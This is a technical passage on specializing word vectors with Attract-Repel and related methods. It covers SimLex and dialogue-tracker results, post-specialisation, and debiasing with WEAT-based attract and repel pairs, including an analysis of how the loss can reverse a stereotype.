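For that comparison, Mrkšić and colleagues ran both methods on the same starting vectors with the same word pairs. The English lists had 640,000 synonym and 5,000 antonym pairs, the German lists 135,000 and 2,000, the Italian lists 159,000 and 7,000, and the Russian lists 48,000 and 1,000. In *Post-Specialisation*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) describe the same English sources but count 11,939 antonym pairs, possibly because they counted each pair in both directions. Even by this higher count, antonyms make up less than 2 percent of the English lists.

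In another run, Mrkšić and colleagues added pairs that cross languages, such as English *sweet* and Italian *dolce*, and edited the vectors of all four languages together. This brought the total to about 2.5 million pairs, nearly 90,000 of them antonyms. The table gives the correlation of the English vectors with human ratings in SimLex-999.

| Pairs used | Counter-fitting | Attract-Repel |
|---|---|---|
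| None (GloVe as trained) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| English antonyms | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| English synonyms | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| English synonyms and antonyms | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All pairs from four languages | 0.53 | 0.71 |

On average, each antonym pair raised the score far more than each synonym pair. About 5,000 antonym pairs raised it by 0.10, while 640,000 synonym pairs raised it by 0.24. Adding the antonyms to the synonyms raised it by another 0.09, so the two kinds of pair mostly correct different errors.

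Antonyms barely helped counter-fitting in the 2017 tests, but in 2016, WordNet antonyms alone raised the score of its GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.52. The tests used different ratings and vocabularies, which may explain part of the discrepancy. WordNet, which was made by hand, may also be a better source of antonyms than BabelNet, which was used in 2017.

Mrkšić and colleagues did not run retrofitting or Paragram. They used the synonym-only rows as a substitute, reasoning that both methods use parts of the same losses. The substitute is rough because retrofitting holds words to their starting points far more firmly than Attract-Repel does.

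They also reported that Attract-Repel did substantially better than counter-fitting in every experiment. This is nearly right, but with antonyms alone, counter-fitting was slightly ahead in Italian (0.47 against 0.45) and Russian (0.42 against 0.41). With synonyms, counter-fitting did worse than Attract-Repel in all four languages, and in German and Italian it scored below the unedited vectors.

These figures come from a version of SimLex-999 with new ratings, so they can't be compared directly with scores in other papers. On the original ratings, the 0.71 score becomes 0.751, and English vectors edited together with only French ones reached 0.754. The average correlation between one rater and the group's combined ranking is 0.78, so the best vectors agreed with the group almost as well as a typical rater did. Counter-fitting reached 0.74 in 2016, but it started from the Paragram-SL999 vectors,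 which Wieting and colleagues had tuned on SimLex-999 itself.

Pairs that cross languages help because they can reveal synonyms within a language. Two English words with the same Irish translation, for example, probably mean nearly the same thing, even if no English list pairs them. The benefit is greatest for languages with few resources. Editing Croatian vectors together with English ones raised the Croatian score from 0.21 to 0.62, without any list of Croatian synonyms.

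Much of the SimLex-999 score comes from the word pairs. Mrkšić and colleagues replaced the trained vectors with random ones, which scored 0.01. After Attract-Repel, the random vectors scored 0.54 with the English pairs and 0.66 with pairs from all four languages. Vectors never trained on text can thus score much higher than ordinary GloVe vectors. This is probably because 93.7 percent of the words in SimLex-999 appear in the English lists, as Vulić and colleagues point out. A high score therefore mainly shows that the lists agree with human judgement and that the procedure has encoded them in the vectors. Training on text still helps somewhat, since GloVe vectors reached 0.65 with the English pairs.

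### Scores in a dialogue system

In a harder test, Mrkšić and colleagues put the vectors into a working program, the Neural Belief Tracker, to see whether they improved it. They used the 1,200 typed restaurant dialogues of WOZ 2.0 and had them translated into Italian and German. The tracker keeps its word vectors fixed during training, so it must recognise an unfamiliar word such as *affordable* by its position near a familiar one. Accuracy is again the percentage of turns in which the tracker gets every search criterion right.

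| Vectors | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained on text | 77.6 | 71.2 | 46.6 |
| Attract-Repel, pairs from one language | 80.9 | 72.7 | 52.4 |
| Attract-Repel, pairs from four languages | 80.3 | 75.3 | 55.7 |
| Bilingual vectors by Vulić and Korhonen | 81.6 | 71.8 | 50.5 |

Attract-Repel improved accuracy in all three languages. In English, vectors that Vulić and Korhonen built from bilingual text in 2016 were more accurate, at 81.6, despite a SimLex score of only 0.32. That accuracy is the better of two results, one for vectors trained with Italian and one for vectors trained with German, so chance may have raised it slightly. In the other English results, too, a higher SimLex score did not go with higher accuracy. Three sets of vectors scored 0.32 on SimLex and had accuracies of 77.6, 78.2 and 81.6, while a fourth scored 0.40 and had the lowest accuracy, 71.7. Adding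 pairs from other languages raised Attract-Repel's SimLex score from 0.65 to 0.71, but its English accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

A SimLex score can therefore confirm that an edit has changed the vectors as intended, but it is a poor guide to how useful they will be. Doubling the score from 0.32 to 0.65 improved the dialogue system by only 3.3 points, and even that figure is uncertain. The baseline GloVe vectors scored 77.6 on WOZ 2.0 in the Attract-Repel paper, but 80.1 in the original Neural Belief Tracker experiments and 79.7 in tests by Vulić and colleagues, who averaged five training runs and measured a gain of 2.0 points from Attract-Repel. The benefit seems real, since it recurs across languages and papers, but it is about as large as the differences between the reported baselines.

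This is probably partly because the tracker has its own layers, which learn from the training dialogues how to use the vectors. Programs that rely directly on cosines are less able to compensate for flaws in the vectors. Vulić and colleagues tested one such program, Light-LS, which simplifies text by replacing difficult words with easier ones nearby in the vector space. It should replace *automobile* with *car*, not *wheel*. Attract-Repel raised its accuracy from 57.8 to 69.8 percent with fastText vectors and from 56.0 to 64.4 percent with skip-gram vectors. With GloVe, accuracy rose only from 66.0 to 67.6 percent, so using cosines directly does not guarantee a large improvement either.

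### Words that appear in no pair

Attract-Repel doesn't change the vectors of words outside its lists. The lists contain hundreds of thousands of English pairs, but these reuse a limited set of words. Vulić and colleagues found that they covered only 16.6 percent of the skip-gram vocabulary and 15.3 percent of the 200,000 most frequent words in fastText. SimLex-999 scores don't reflect this gap because nearly all the words in that dataset are covered. In the restaurant dialogues, 36.3 percent of the words were missing from the lists.

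Attract-Repel moves some word vectors and leaves most of the vocabulary in its original position. The cosine similarity between a word that moves and one that doesn't can change, even though no synonym or antonym pair specifies how the two should relate.

Vulić and colleagues proposed post-specialisation to extend Attract-Repel's edits to words that were in no pair. It trains a neural network on the listed words to predict each word's edited vector from its original one, then applies the network to the remaining words. The network has five hidden layers. Its loss, which resembles the attract term, penalises a predicted vector unless it is closer to the word's actual edited vector than to those of 25 other words, by a margin of 0.6.

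To test this fairly, the researchers removed every pair containing a test word, so the network had to predict the vectors of all the test words. The table compares results from these reduced lists with results from the full lists, using GloVe vectors and the original SimLex ratings.

| | SimLex, test words removed | SimLex, full lists | Dialogue, test words removed | Dialogue, full lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
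| GloVe as trained | 0.408 | 0.408 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Attract-Repel | 0.408 | 0.690 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| Attract-Repel and the network | 0.603 | 0.705 | 82.7 | 83.5 |

Attract-Repel alone gains nothing when the test words are missing from the lists, as its design implies. The network recovers about two thirds of the lost improvement on SimLex without training on any pair that contains those words, so what it learns from some words evidently carries over to others. A network without hidden layers, which can only apply one linear transformation to the whole space, scored 0.548 at best, so the edit is more complicated than a rotation or a stretch.

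The dialogue tracker scored 82.7 percent with the network's predictions, even when every word in the restaurant dialogues was removed from the lists. That was one point higher than its score with Attract-Repel and the full lists. Approximating the changes consistently for all words apparently helped the tracker more than making exact changes to two thirds of them.

Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Propagation and Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer of Word Vector Specialization*, tried to make the predictions more realistic. They added a second network, the discriminator, trained to distinguish predicted vectors from those Attract-Repel produced. The first network is trained both to match its targets and to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies. They used the same million synonym pairs as LEAR and 380,873 antonym pairs, all from WordNet and Roget's Thesaurus.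 On GloVe with the test words removed, the discriminator raised the SimLex score only from 0.645 to 0.652. The gain on skip-gram vectors was somewhat larger, from 0.553 to 0.581. The discriminator improved the dialogue system's score by 0.7 points but made text simplification with GloVe slightly worse.

A more useful result is that the network can improve vectors for languages without a thesaurus. Ponti and colleagues aligned the Italian and German vector spaces with the English one without a dictionary, then applied the network trained on English. SimLex scores rose from 0.297 to 0.431 for Italian and from 0.417 to 0.525 for German, and dialogue accuracy rose by about three points in each language.

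Glavaš and Vulić (2018), in *Explicit Retrofitting of Distributional Word Vectors*, dropped Attract-Repel and trained a network directly on the word pairs. The target distance between a pair's new vectors is 0 for synonyms and 2, the largest possible cosine distance, for antonyms. They also paired each of the two words with its four nearest neighbours in the original space, using the original distances as targets, so one synonym or antonym pair yields nine training examples. A further penalty keeps the new vectors close to the old ones.

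Glavaš and Vulić's method pushes antonyms further apart than the other methods do. It aims for a cosine distance of 2, which means the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Counter-fitting requires only a right angle, and Attract-Repel requires only that antonyms be as far from each other as from the furthest word in the batch. Glavaš and Vulić report large gains over the unedited vectors in word similarity, text simplification and dialogue. Coverage is no longer a problem because the network computes a new vector for any word. DebiasNet later applied the same approach to social bias.

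### Hierarchies and language models

LEAR, the variant that gives general words longer vectors than specific ones, extends the method to relations that hold in only one direction. To judge whether one word is a kind of another, Vulić and Mrkšić add the cosine distance between the two vectors to a measure of their difference in length. *Terrier* counts as a kind of *animal* because the angle between their vectors is small and the vector for *animal* is longer. On HyperLex, a set of 2,616 word pairs that people rated for how far the first is a type of the second, LEAR raised the best correlation with those ratings from 0.540 to 0.686. The extra training pairs came from WordNet's hierarchy, so this result also depends heavily on the reference work.

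From about 2019, pretrained language models such as BERT replaced static vectors in most systems, and researchers applied the word lists to these models. In *LEXFIT*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on the synonym and antonym lists that Ponti and colleagues had used. They fed it single words without a sentence, adjusted it so that synonyms received similar vectors, and then averaged over the model's layers to get one fixed vector per word. Because all words share the model's parameters, training on some pairs also changes the vectors of words that appear in no pair, which largely removes the coverage problem that the 2018 papers addressed.

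Vulić and colleagues relied much less on antonyms. They compared several losses, and only one version of one loss used the antonym list. That version trained BERT to classify word pairs as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated words. The other losses rank synonyms above random pairings, much as Paragram did, and one of them came from work on training sentence encoders.

Without this training, BERT's vectors judged English word similarity somewhat better than fastText's, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.44 when the researchers chose the best layers, but they did worse in several other languages. Vulić and colleagues found that after the training, BERT's vectors beat fastText's in eight languages and on four kinds of task, including translating single words and simplifying text. They concluded by asking how useful traditional word vectors still were. The older procedure can also be used with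 a language model. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, a 2024 survey and study, describes a method that derives static vectors from the model and then retrofits them.

Newer models come close to Attract-Repel's results on SimLex-999 without using lists of synonym and antonym pairs. The commercial text-embedding models that Ranjan prompted in 2025 scored 0.69, while Attract-Repel's best vectors from 2017 scored 0.754 using lists that contained nearly every word in the test.

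## Turning target and attribute sets into synonym and antonym pairs

Researchers can weaken a stereotype with Attract-Repel by changing the word pairs and leaving the algorithm as it is. They describe the stereotype as four sets of words, then pair the words by a fixed rule.

### Target sets and attribute sets

The four sets come from the Implicit Association Test in psychology. In this test, people respond faster when they pair concepts they find similar, such as flowers and pleasant words, than when they pair concepts they find different, such as insects and pleasant words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the test to word vectors as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

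Both tests compare two target sets, T1 and T2, by their links to two attribute sets, A1 and A2. For the stereotype that men have careers and women have families, T1 could contain career words, T2 family words, A1 male words and A2 female words. The order matters because T1 is stereotypically linked to A1, and T2 to A2. Each set contains several words because many words have more than one meaning, which makes comparing two single words unreliable.

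*A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of specifying a bias. An implicit specification consists of the target sets alone, for example science words and art words. It assumes that the two sets differ in relation to some attribute, such as gender, but lists no words for that attribute. An explicit specification adds either one attribute set or two opposing ones. "Implicit" here refers to the unlisted attribute, not to unconscious attitudes as in the Implicit Association Test.

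Most debiasing methods need only an implicit specification, but Attract-Repel needs an explicit one, with two attribute sets. With only career words and family words, no pair could link either set to men or women. Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *DEBIE*, describe a public tool that converts an explicit specification into an implicit one by discarding the attributes. The reverse conversion requires adding attribute words.

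Which sets count as targets is partly convention. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, use male and female words as targets and words for careers and family life as attributes. The sixth of the ten original WEAT tests also has male and female names as its targets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the names with general words such as *man* and *she*, because their test of coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) contains no names. They also made the gender words the attributes, as Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*. Swapping targets and attributes does not affect Attract-Repel, because it produces the same pairs.

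### The WEAT statistic and effect size

WEAT begins with a score for each target word $t$, its average similarity to the words in A1 minus its average similarity to the words in A2:

$$s(t)=\overline{\cos}(t,A_1)-\overline{\cos}(t,A_2).$$

The line over the cosine marks an average over all the words in the set. A positive score means that the word is closer to A1. The WEAT statistic adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts one total from the other:

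$$S=\sum_{t\in T_1}s(t)-\sum_{t\in T_2}s(t).$$

A positive $S$ indicates the stereotyped association, and a negative one indicates the reverse. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, Caliskan and colleagues pool the target words, split them into two equal groups in every possible way and calculate the share of splits that give a higher value. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 splits.

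Papers usually report the effect size, which divides the difference between the two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_1}s(t)-\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T_2}s(t)}{\operatorname{std}_{t\in T_1\cup T_2}s(t)}.$$

With target sets of equal size, $d$ is at most 2. The table gives Caliskan and colleagues' results for the three gender tests that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later used. Each set contained eight words.

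| Test | Sets compared | GloVe | word2vec | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT 6 | Career and family, male and female names | 1.81 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| WEAT 7 | Math and arts, male and female words | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| WEAT 8 | Science and arts, male and female words | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

The figures for people come from the psychological studies. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the figures for vectors, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words. The scores on WEAT 6 are close to the maximum, so the two target sets hardly overlap in their associations with the attributes.

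With sets of only eight words, chance can also strongly affect the result. Lauscher and colleagues ran WEAT 8 on one set of word2vec vectors and got an effect size of 0.81, which they could not distinguish from chance, even though psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

The effect size has another weakness as a measure of debiasing. It measures how cleanly gender separates the two target sets, not how strongly any word leans towards men or women. If an edit halved every target word's score, the standard deviation would also halve, and $d$ would stay the same.

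### A maximum in place of the mean

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues print a formula that takes the maximum similarity to the words in an attribute set, instead of the average used in the original, so only the closest word in each set counts.

The choice between the mean and the maximum could reverse a result. Suppose a target word has cosines of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 with three male words, and 0.3 with each of three female words. Subtracting the female mean from the male mean gives −0.07, a slight lean towards the female words, but subtracting the maximums gives 0.20, a lean towards the male words.

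The maximum in the formula is probably a misprint, because the sentence that introduces the formula describes a difference in mean similarity. In *embedding_bias*, a repository of code for the Spanish experiments, rimusa also credits an earlier WEAT program by Lauscher and Glavaš, and Lauscher and colleagues define WEAT with the mean. This evidence is indirect, since it does not include the line of code that produced the published scores. That line is worth checking before trying to reproduce them.

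Katô and Miyao, who repeated the English experiments, define the statistic with the mean. Their printed formula for the effect size also contains an error: it uses the target sets in one place where it should use the attribute sets.

### Four words in a plane

As an example of how the score works, suppose T1 contains only *career*, T2 only *family*, A1 only *he* and A2 only *she*. Their vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, with *he* at 0°, *career* at 30°, *family* at 60° and *she* at 90°.

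| Cosine | he | she | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| career | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.366 |
| family | 0.500 | 0.866 | −0.366 |

*Career* is 30° from *he* and 60° from *she*, and *family* is 60° from *he* and 30° from *she*. The WEAT statistic is 0.366 + 0.366 = 0.732. It would be zero if *career* and *family* pointed in the same direction, whether at 45° or any other angle.

The effect size $d$ is not useful here because, with one word per set, any difference between the two scores counts as perfect separation. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.366, so $d$ is exactly 2, the maximum. If *career* were at 44° and *family* at 46°, the raw statistic would fall to 0.049, but $d$ would still be 2. The raw statistic is therefore the better measure of what happens to these four words.

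### The pairing rule

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe their pairs through examples such as *she* and *analyst*. Katô and Miyao write the rule out in set notation. The product T1×A2 stands for every pair with one word from T1 and one from A2. To debias the vectors,

- every pair in T1×A2 and T2×A1 is an attract pair;
- every pair in T1×A1 and T2×A2 is a repel pair.

To over-bias them, the two lists change places. In the four-word example, debiasing gives these instructions:

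| | he | she |
|---|---|---|
| career | repel | attract |
| family | attract | repel |

The pairs specify which word vectors to pull together or push apart, even when the words are not synonyms or antonyms. For example, *she* and *analyst* form an attract pair without being synonyms, and *she* and *housekeeper* form a repel pair without being antonyms. A thesaurus pair can be checked against a dictionary, but choosing these pairs requires judging which associations are stereotypes and which of those stereotypes are unwanted. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues relied on US labour statistics and the Implicit Association Test to identify the stereotypes.

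It is not always obvious which attribute set to link with which target set. For a test of hate speech detection, Katô and Miyao linked male words with hateful words and female words with harmless ones. For a test of racial bias, they linked words typical of African-American tweets with hateful words and words typical of white users' tweets with harmless ones. Reversing the attribute sets in either case would have strengthened the bias that the procedure was meant to weaken.

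The rule matches WEAT closely. If both attribute sets contain $m$ words, the WEAT statistic can be rearranged as

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\sum_{\text{repel pairs}}\cos(t,a)-\sum_{\text{attract pairs}}\cos(t,a)\Big],$$

where the pairs are those for debiasing. In the example, this is (0.866 + 0.866) − (0.500 + 0.500) = 0.732. Every cosine that raises the score belongs to a repel pair, and every cosine that lowers it belongs to an attract pair.

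When debiasing and testing use the same words, a lower WEAT score is therefore almost guaranteed. It shows that the algorithm worked on those words, but not that it removed the bias from others. Lauscher and colleagues avoided this problem by editing with one group of words and testing with another. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues included the WEAT words in their lists for the edit, which suited their purpose because they needed vectors with a wide range of WEAT scores.

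The rule can also reverse a stereotype instead of neutralizing it. A neutral result would put *career* at equal distances from *he* and *she*, but an attract pair has zero loss only when its two words are closer to each other than to any other word in the batch. If *he* is in the batch, the pair *career* and *she* reaches zero loss only when *career* is closer to *she* than to *he*.

### Expanding the lists

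Eight words cover only a little of a concept such as science, so researchers add similar words. Lauscher and colleagues added the nearest neighbours of each word, using four per word for the science and arts test and two per word for a test with longer lists. They also tried taking synonyms directly from WordNet, but found fewer and less accurate words.

They searched in vectors that Ponti and colleagues had already specialised for similarity, to avoid words that are merely associated with the original ones. Some odd words got in all the same:

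| Set | Some of the added words |
|---|---|
| Science | biophysics, astrophysics, test, learning |
| Arts | orchestra, poem, untried, hop |
| Male | nephew, grandpa, beget, theirs |
| Female | niece, grandma, sire, theirs, jealously |

Several of these errors occur because a word has two meanings but only one static vector. *Untried* is close in meaning to the adjective *novel*, and *beget* to the verb *father*.

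*Theirs* is in both the male and the female set because Lauscher and colleagues discarded a neighbour only if it was among the original words of another set, and *theirs* was in none of them. Under the pairing rule above, which their own methods did not use, *theirs* would form both an attract pair and a repel pair with every target word, and the two would work against each other.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expanded their lists much further. They merged the words of WEAT 6, 7 and 8, setting career, math and science words against family and arts words. Without duplicates, the three tests have 63 words: 24 for career, math and science, 17 for family and arts, and 11 for each gender. For each word, they took the 100 nearest neighbours in a set of ready-made vectors from spaCy, a language-processing library. This could have given up to 6,300 new words, but many words shared neighbours and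 the researchers removed odd ones by hand, so the final sets had 200 to 400 words.

They also tried the edit with the exact WEAT words. The trends were similar but smaller, so they kept the longer lists as the more realistic choice.

When Katô and Miyao repeated the expansion with 100 neighbours, *girly* appeared among the male words. Ordinary vectors place opposites close together, so a search for words near *boy* or *man* also finds words about girls and women. Distant neighbours are more likely than close ones to be words about the other gender, and Katô and Miyao reduced the number from 100 to 10.

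One misplaced word does more damage here than one false synonym in a thesaurus, because the rule pairs it with every target word. If the two target sets have 300 words each, putting *girly* in the male set produces 600 wrong pairs. These pairs move career words away from *girly* and family words towards it, which reinforces the stereotype the edit was meant to weaken.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do not define what makes a word odd. Katô and Miyao, for example, removed *kid* from a male set and *purple* from a set of pleasant words. For first names, they used a database with the racial and ethnic distribution of 136,000 names to find and remove names that did not fit. These choices are reasonable, but another careful person would make some of them differently. Katô and Miyao also could not start from the same neighbours, because the spaCy vectors that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had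 used were no longer available for download.

### Taking the words from the test data

The WEAT lists cover general gender stereotypes, which may not be the ones that matter in a particular system. Katô and Miyao therefore also took words from the datasets they used to test their systems. For the coreference test, T1 and T2 were the occupations classed in the dataset as typically male and typically female. One attribute set contained only *he* and *him*, and the other only *she* and *her*. Katô and Miyao then expanded these lists with neighbours as before.

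For hate speech, no ready-made lists existed. Katô and Miyao ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how common a word $w$ is in tweets with a given label $l$ with how common it is overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(l,w)=\log_2\frac{P(w\mid l)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that is four times as common in hateful tweets as in all tweets scores 2. They left out words found in fewer than ten tweets, collected the 40 highest-scoring words for each label and chose from these by hand.

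The last step was necessary because some candidates did not fit their category. The words most typical of tweets about men included *he's*, *boy* and *king*, but also *tomorrow*, *health* and *bill*. The words most typical of hateful tweets included *flourish*. Katô and Miyao kept five of the male candidates and three of the female ones, then added the counterpart of each, such as *queen* for *king*.

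Their racial lists are harder to interpret. The words for white users include *automatically*, *series* and *weeks*, and those for African-American users include *goin*, *bruh* and *ain't*. These words reflect how people in the dataset write, and most do not refer to a group. Editing vectors with these lists moves the words of a writing style closer to harmless words or further from them. That may be exactly right for a hate speech detector that misjudges a dialect, but it addresses a different kind of bias than lists of names do.

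### Rebuilding the lists for Spanish

Lauscher and Glavaš translated WEAT into several languages, including Spanish, to create XWEAT. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the Spanish version too literal. It kept names such as *Amy*, which is rare in Spanish-speaking countries and sounds upper-class there. It also translated *firearm* as *arma de fuego*, which is three words and so has no vector of its own.

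A more serious problem was grammatical gender. Spanish nouns are masculine or feminine, and words of the same gender tend to have similar vectors because they appear with the same articles and adjective endings. Nearly all the nouns in the science and arts lists were feminine, including *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture) and *novela* (novel). Their closeness to words for women may therefore reflect grammar rather than a stereotype.

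How far this distorts WEAT depends on how much the lists differ in grammatical gender. Suppose grammar adds the same small amount to the cosine of any two words of the same gender. If both target sets were entirely feminine, this amount would cancel out when WEAT subtracts one set's score from the other's, but if one set had more feminine words, part of it would remain and look like bias.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the abstract nouns with the masculine and feminine forms of words such as *científico* and *científica*. Their science list has six words of each gender and their arts list has eight of each, so a constant effect of grammatical gender cancels out. The balance is still imperfect because *física* and *química* mean both a female physicist or chemist and the subjects themselves. Their vectors mix the person with the field, while those of *físico* and *químico* do not.

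It is less clear which pairs they used to edit the Spanish vectors for gender. The description of the method mentions male and female words with pleasant and unpleasant ones, but the printed gender lists contain science and arts words. If the edit used pleasant and unpleasant words while WEAT measured science and arts, the pairs would not closely match what the score measures.

They also wrote a new test for bias against migrants, based on first names and pleasant or unpleasant words. Because they considered class and migrant status closely related, they took the names from a study in which people ranked names by social class. *Agustina* and *Joaquín* stand for non-migrants, and *Britney* and *Brayan* for migrants. The test may therefore measure prejudice about class as much as about migration.

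Expansion worked less well in Spanish too. One English word often corresponds to several Spanish forms, and each needs its own pairs. The vectors used to find neighbours came mostly from news and scientific writing, so the neighbours were formal words, but the edit was meant for tweets.

### Counting the pairs

With eight words in each set, T1×A2 and T2×A1 contain 64 pairs each, which makes 128 attract pairs. T1×A1 and T2×A2 give 128 repel pairs. If $|T_1|$ stands for the number of words in T1, and likewise for the other sets, the number of attract pairs minus the number of repel pairs is

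$$(|T_1|-|T_2|)\,(|A_2|-|A_1|),$$

so the two lists are equally long whenever the target sets are the same size or the attribute sets are. After expansion and manual removal the sizes may differ, but seldom by enough to matter. Target sets of 300 and 200 words with attribute sets of 250 and 350 would give 155,000 attract pairs and 145,000 repel pairs.

The table compares stereotype lists of various sizes with the English thesaurus pairs that Mrkšić and colleagues used. The rows for 200 and 400 words are correct only if the sizes Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues report apply to each of the four sets.

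| Lists | Attract pairs | Repel pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One WEAT test, 8 words per set | 128 | 128 | 1:1 |
| WEAT 6, 7 and 8 merged, not expanded | 451 | 451 | 1:1 |
| 200 words per set | 80,000 | 80,000 | 1:1 |
| 400 words per set | 320,000 | 320,000 | 1:1 |
| English thesaurus pairs | about 640,000 | about 5,000 | 128:1 |

The expanded stereotype lists can thus be nearly as long as the thesaurus, but their mix of synonym and antonym pairs is very different. The thesaurus has far fewer antonym pairs than synonym pairs, so most training updates contain no antonyms. With stereotype lists, both kinds of pair run out at the same time. Every full batch contains 50 of each, and the repel term contributes to every update.

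Words also recur far more often in these lists than in a long thesaurus, where a word rarely appears in two attract pairs of the same batch. The smallest stereotype list has only 128 attract pairs, and each word has eight attract partners. If a random batch of 50 pairs contains *career* and *she*, there is about a 97 percent chance that it also pairs *career* with another female word. With 300 words per set, the chance is still about 8 percent. A word's partners will therefore often serve as its negative examples, and the algorithm will push them away in the same step that it pulls them closer.

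Katô and Miyao say that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the settings that had worked best for the thesaurus. Mrkšić and colleagues had chosen those settings for lists in which synonyms vastly outnumbered antonyms and most words had only a few partners. Neither is true of pairs built from target and attribute sets.

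## What the debiasing constraints do to the embedding space

Debiasing with Attract-Repel can reverse a stereotype. With the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues chose for thesaurus pairs, the loss for a small batch of stereotype pairs reaches zero only when career words are much closer to female words than to male ones. This result is derived from their published formula rather than measured, and neither Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues nor Katô and Miyao report it.

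### Zero loss requires a reversed stereotype

Suppose one batch contains *he*, *she*, *career* and *family*. For debiasing, the attract pairs are *career*–*she* and *family*–*he*, and the repel pairs are *career*–*he* and *family*–*she*. Each word appears in one attract pair and one repel pair. Assume for now that a word cannot be its own negative example.

In the pair *career*–*she*, the negative example for *career* is either *he* or *family*, whichever is closer. With an attract margin of 0.6, the hinge gives zero only if *she* is closer to *career* than both of them by at least 0.6. The same applies to *family* and *he*, so zero attract loss requires

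$$\cos(\text{career},\text{she})\ge\cos(\text{career},\text{he})+0.6,$$
$$\cos(\text{family},\text{he})\ge\cos(\text{family},\text{she})+0.6.$$

With one word in each set, the WEAT statistic is

$$S=\big[\cos(\text{career},\text{he})-\cos(\text{career},\text{she})\big]-\big[\cos(\text{family},\text{he})-\cos(\text{family},\text{she})\big].$$

The first bracket is then at most −0.6 and the second at least 0.6, so $S$ is at most −1.2. It equals −1.2 when the two words in each attract pair point the same way and the two pairs are 66.4° apart. Its minimum is −4, when the two pairs point in opposite directions. The repel loss is also zero in both cases, so the formula does not favour the milder reversal over the extreme one.

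A balanced score of 0 leaves a large loss. Each attract hinge is at least as large as it would be with the word's repel partner as the negative example. Adding up the four hinges on that basis gives

$$\mathrm{Att}\ \ge\ 2.4+2S.$$

At balance, the attract loss is therefore at least 2.4. Some comparisons still fail, and they keep moving the vectors except in degenerate cases, such as when *he* and *she* have identical vectors. Over-biasing is the mirror image, and its loss is zero only at a score of 1.2 or more.

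### The four-word example, step by step

The plane example from the previous section began with a WEAT statistic of 0.73. The table shows what happens when every vector repeatedly turns by an angle, in radians, equal to a twentieth of its net pull. At the start, *career* is equally close to *he* and *family*, and *family* is equally close to *she* and *career*. The calculation breaks these ties in favour of *he* and *she*.

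| Steps taken | he | career | family | she | WEAT statistic | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0° | 30.0° | 60.0° | 90.0° | 0.73 | 6.33 |
| 1 | 7.4° | 43.2° | 46.8° | 82.6° | 0.08 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 13.4° | 53.3° | 36.7° | 76.6° | −0.30 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 17.1° | 60.9° | 29.1° | 72.9° | −0.51 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 19.1° | 69.0° | 21.0° | 70.9° | −0.71 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 19.4° | 77.9° | 12.1° | 70.6° | −0.94 | 0.96 |
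| 6 | 9.3° | 76.8° | 13.2° | 80.7° | −1.23 | 0.22 |

After one step the stereotype has almost gone, but the loss is still 4.12. In the second step *career* and *family* change places, and by the sixth *career* is within 4° of *she* and *family* is within 4° of *he*. The loss falls at every step, so someone watching only the loss would not notice when the bias reversed.

The WEAT effect size would show only the change of direction, switching from 2 to −2 in the second step.

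The −1.2 limit does not depend on the step size or the number of dimensions, because it follows from the condition for zero loss.

Debiasing can go too far and reverse a stereotype. Katô and Miyao call such "overly debiased" vectors anti-stereotypically biased, and they changed the formula of one of their bias scores to distinguish a reversed stereotype from the original.

### Changing the margins

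Katô and Miyao varied the settings to produce vectors with many levels of bias. They set each margin to 0 or 1 and used three weights for the penalty, which makes 12 combinations. They used each combination for both debiasing and over-biasing, which produced 24 of their 45 sets of vectors.

The repel margin limits the score in the same way as the attract margin. If *he* must be further from *career* than *she* is by some amount, the first bracket in the WEAT formula is at most minus that amount. At zero loss, the score is therefore at most minus twice the larger margin.

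| Attract margin | Repel margin | Highest WEAT statistic at zero loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | Zero loss is impossible |

The requirements can balance only if both margins are 0 and all four words are equally far from one another. *Career* would then have to be as close to *family* as to *she*. With both margins at 1, no set of vectors can satisfy all the requirements.

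### The penalty for moving

The attract and repel terms keep moving the vectors past the point of balance, so only the penalty or stopping training early can keep them near that point. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the default penalty weight of $10^{-9}$, whereas Katô and Miyao used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The lowest of these is ten million times the default.

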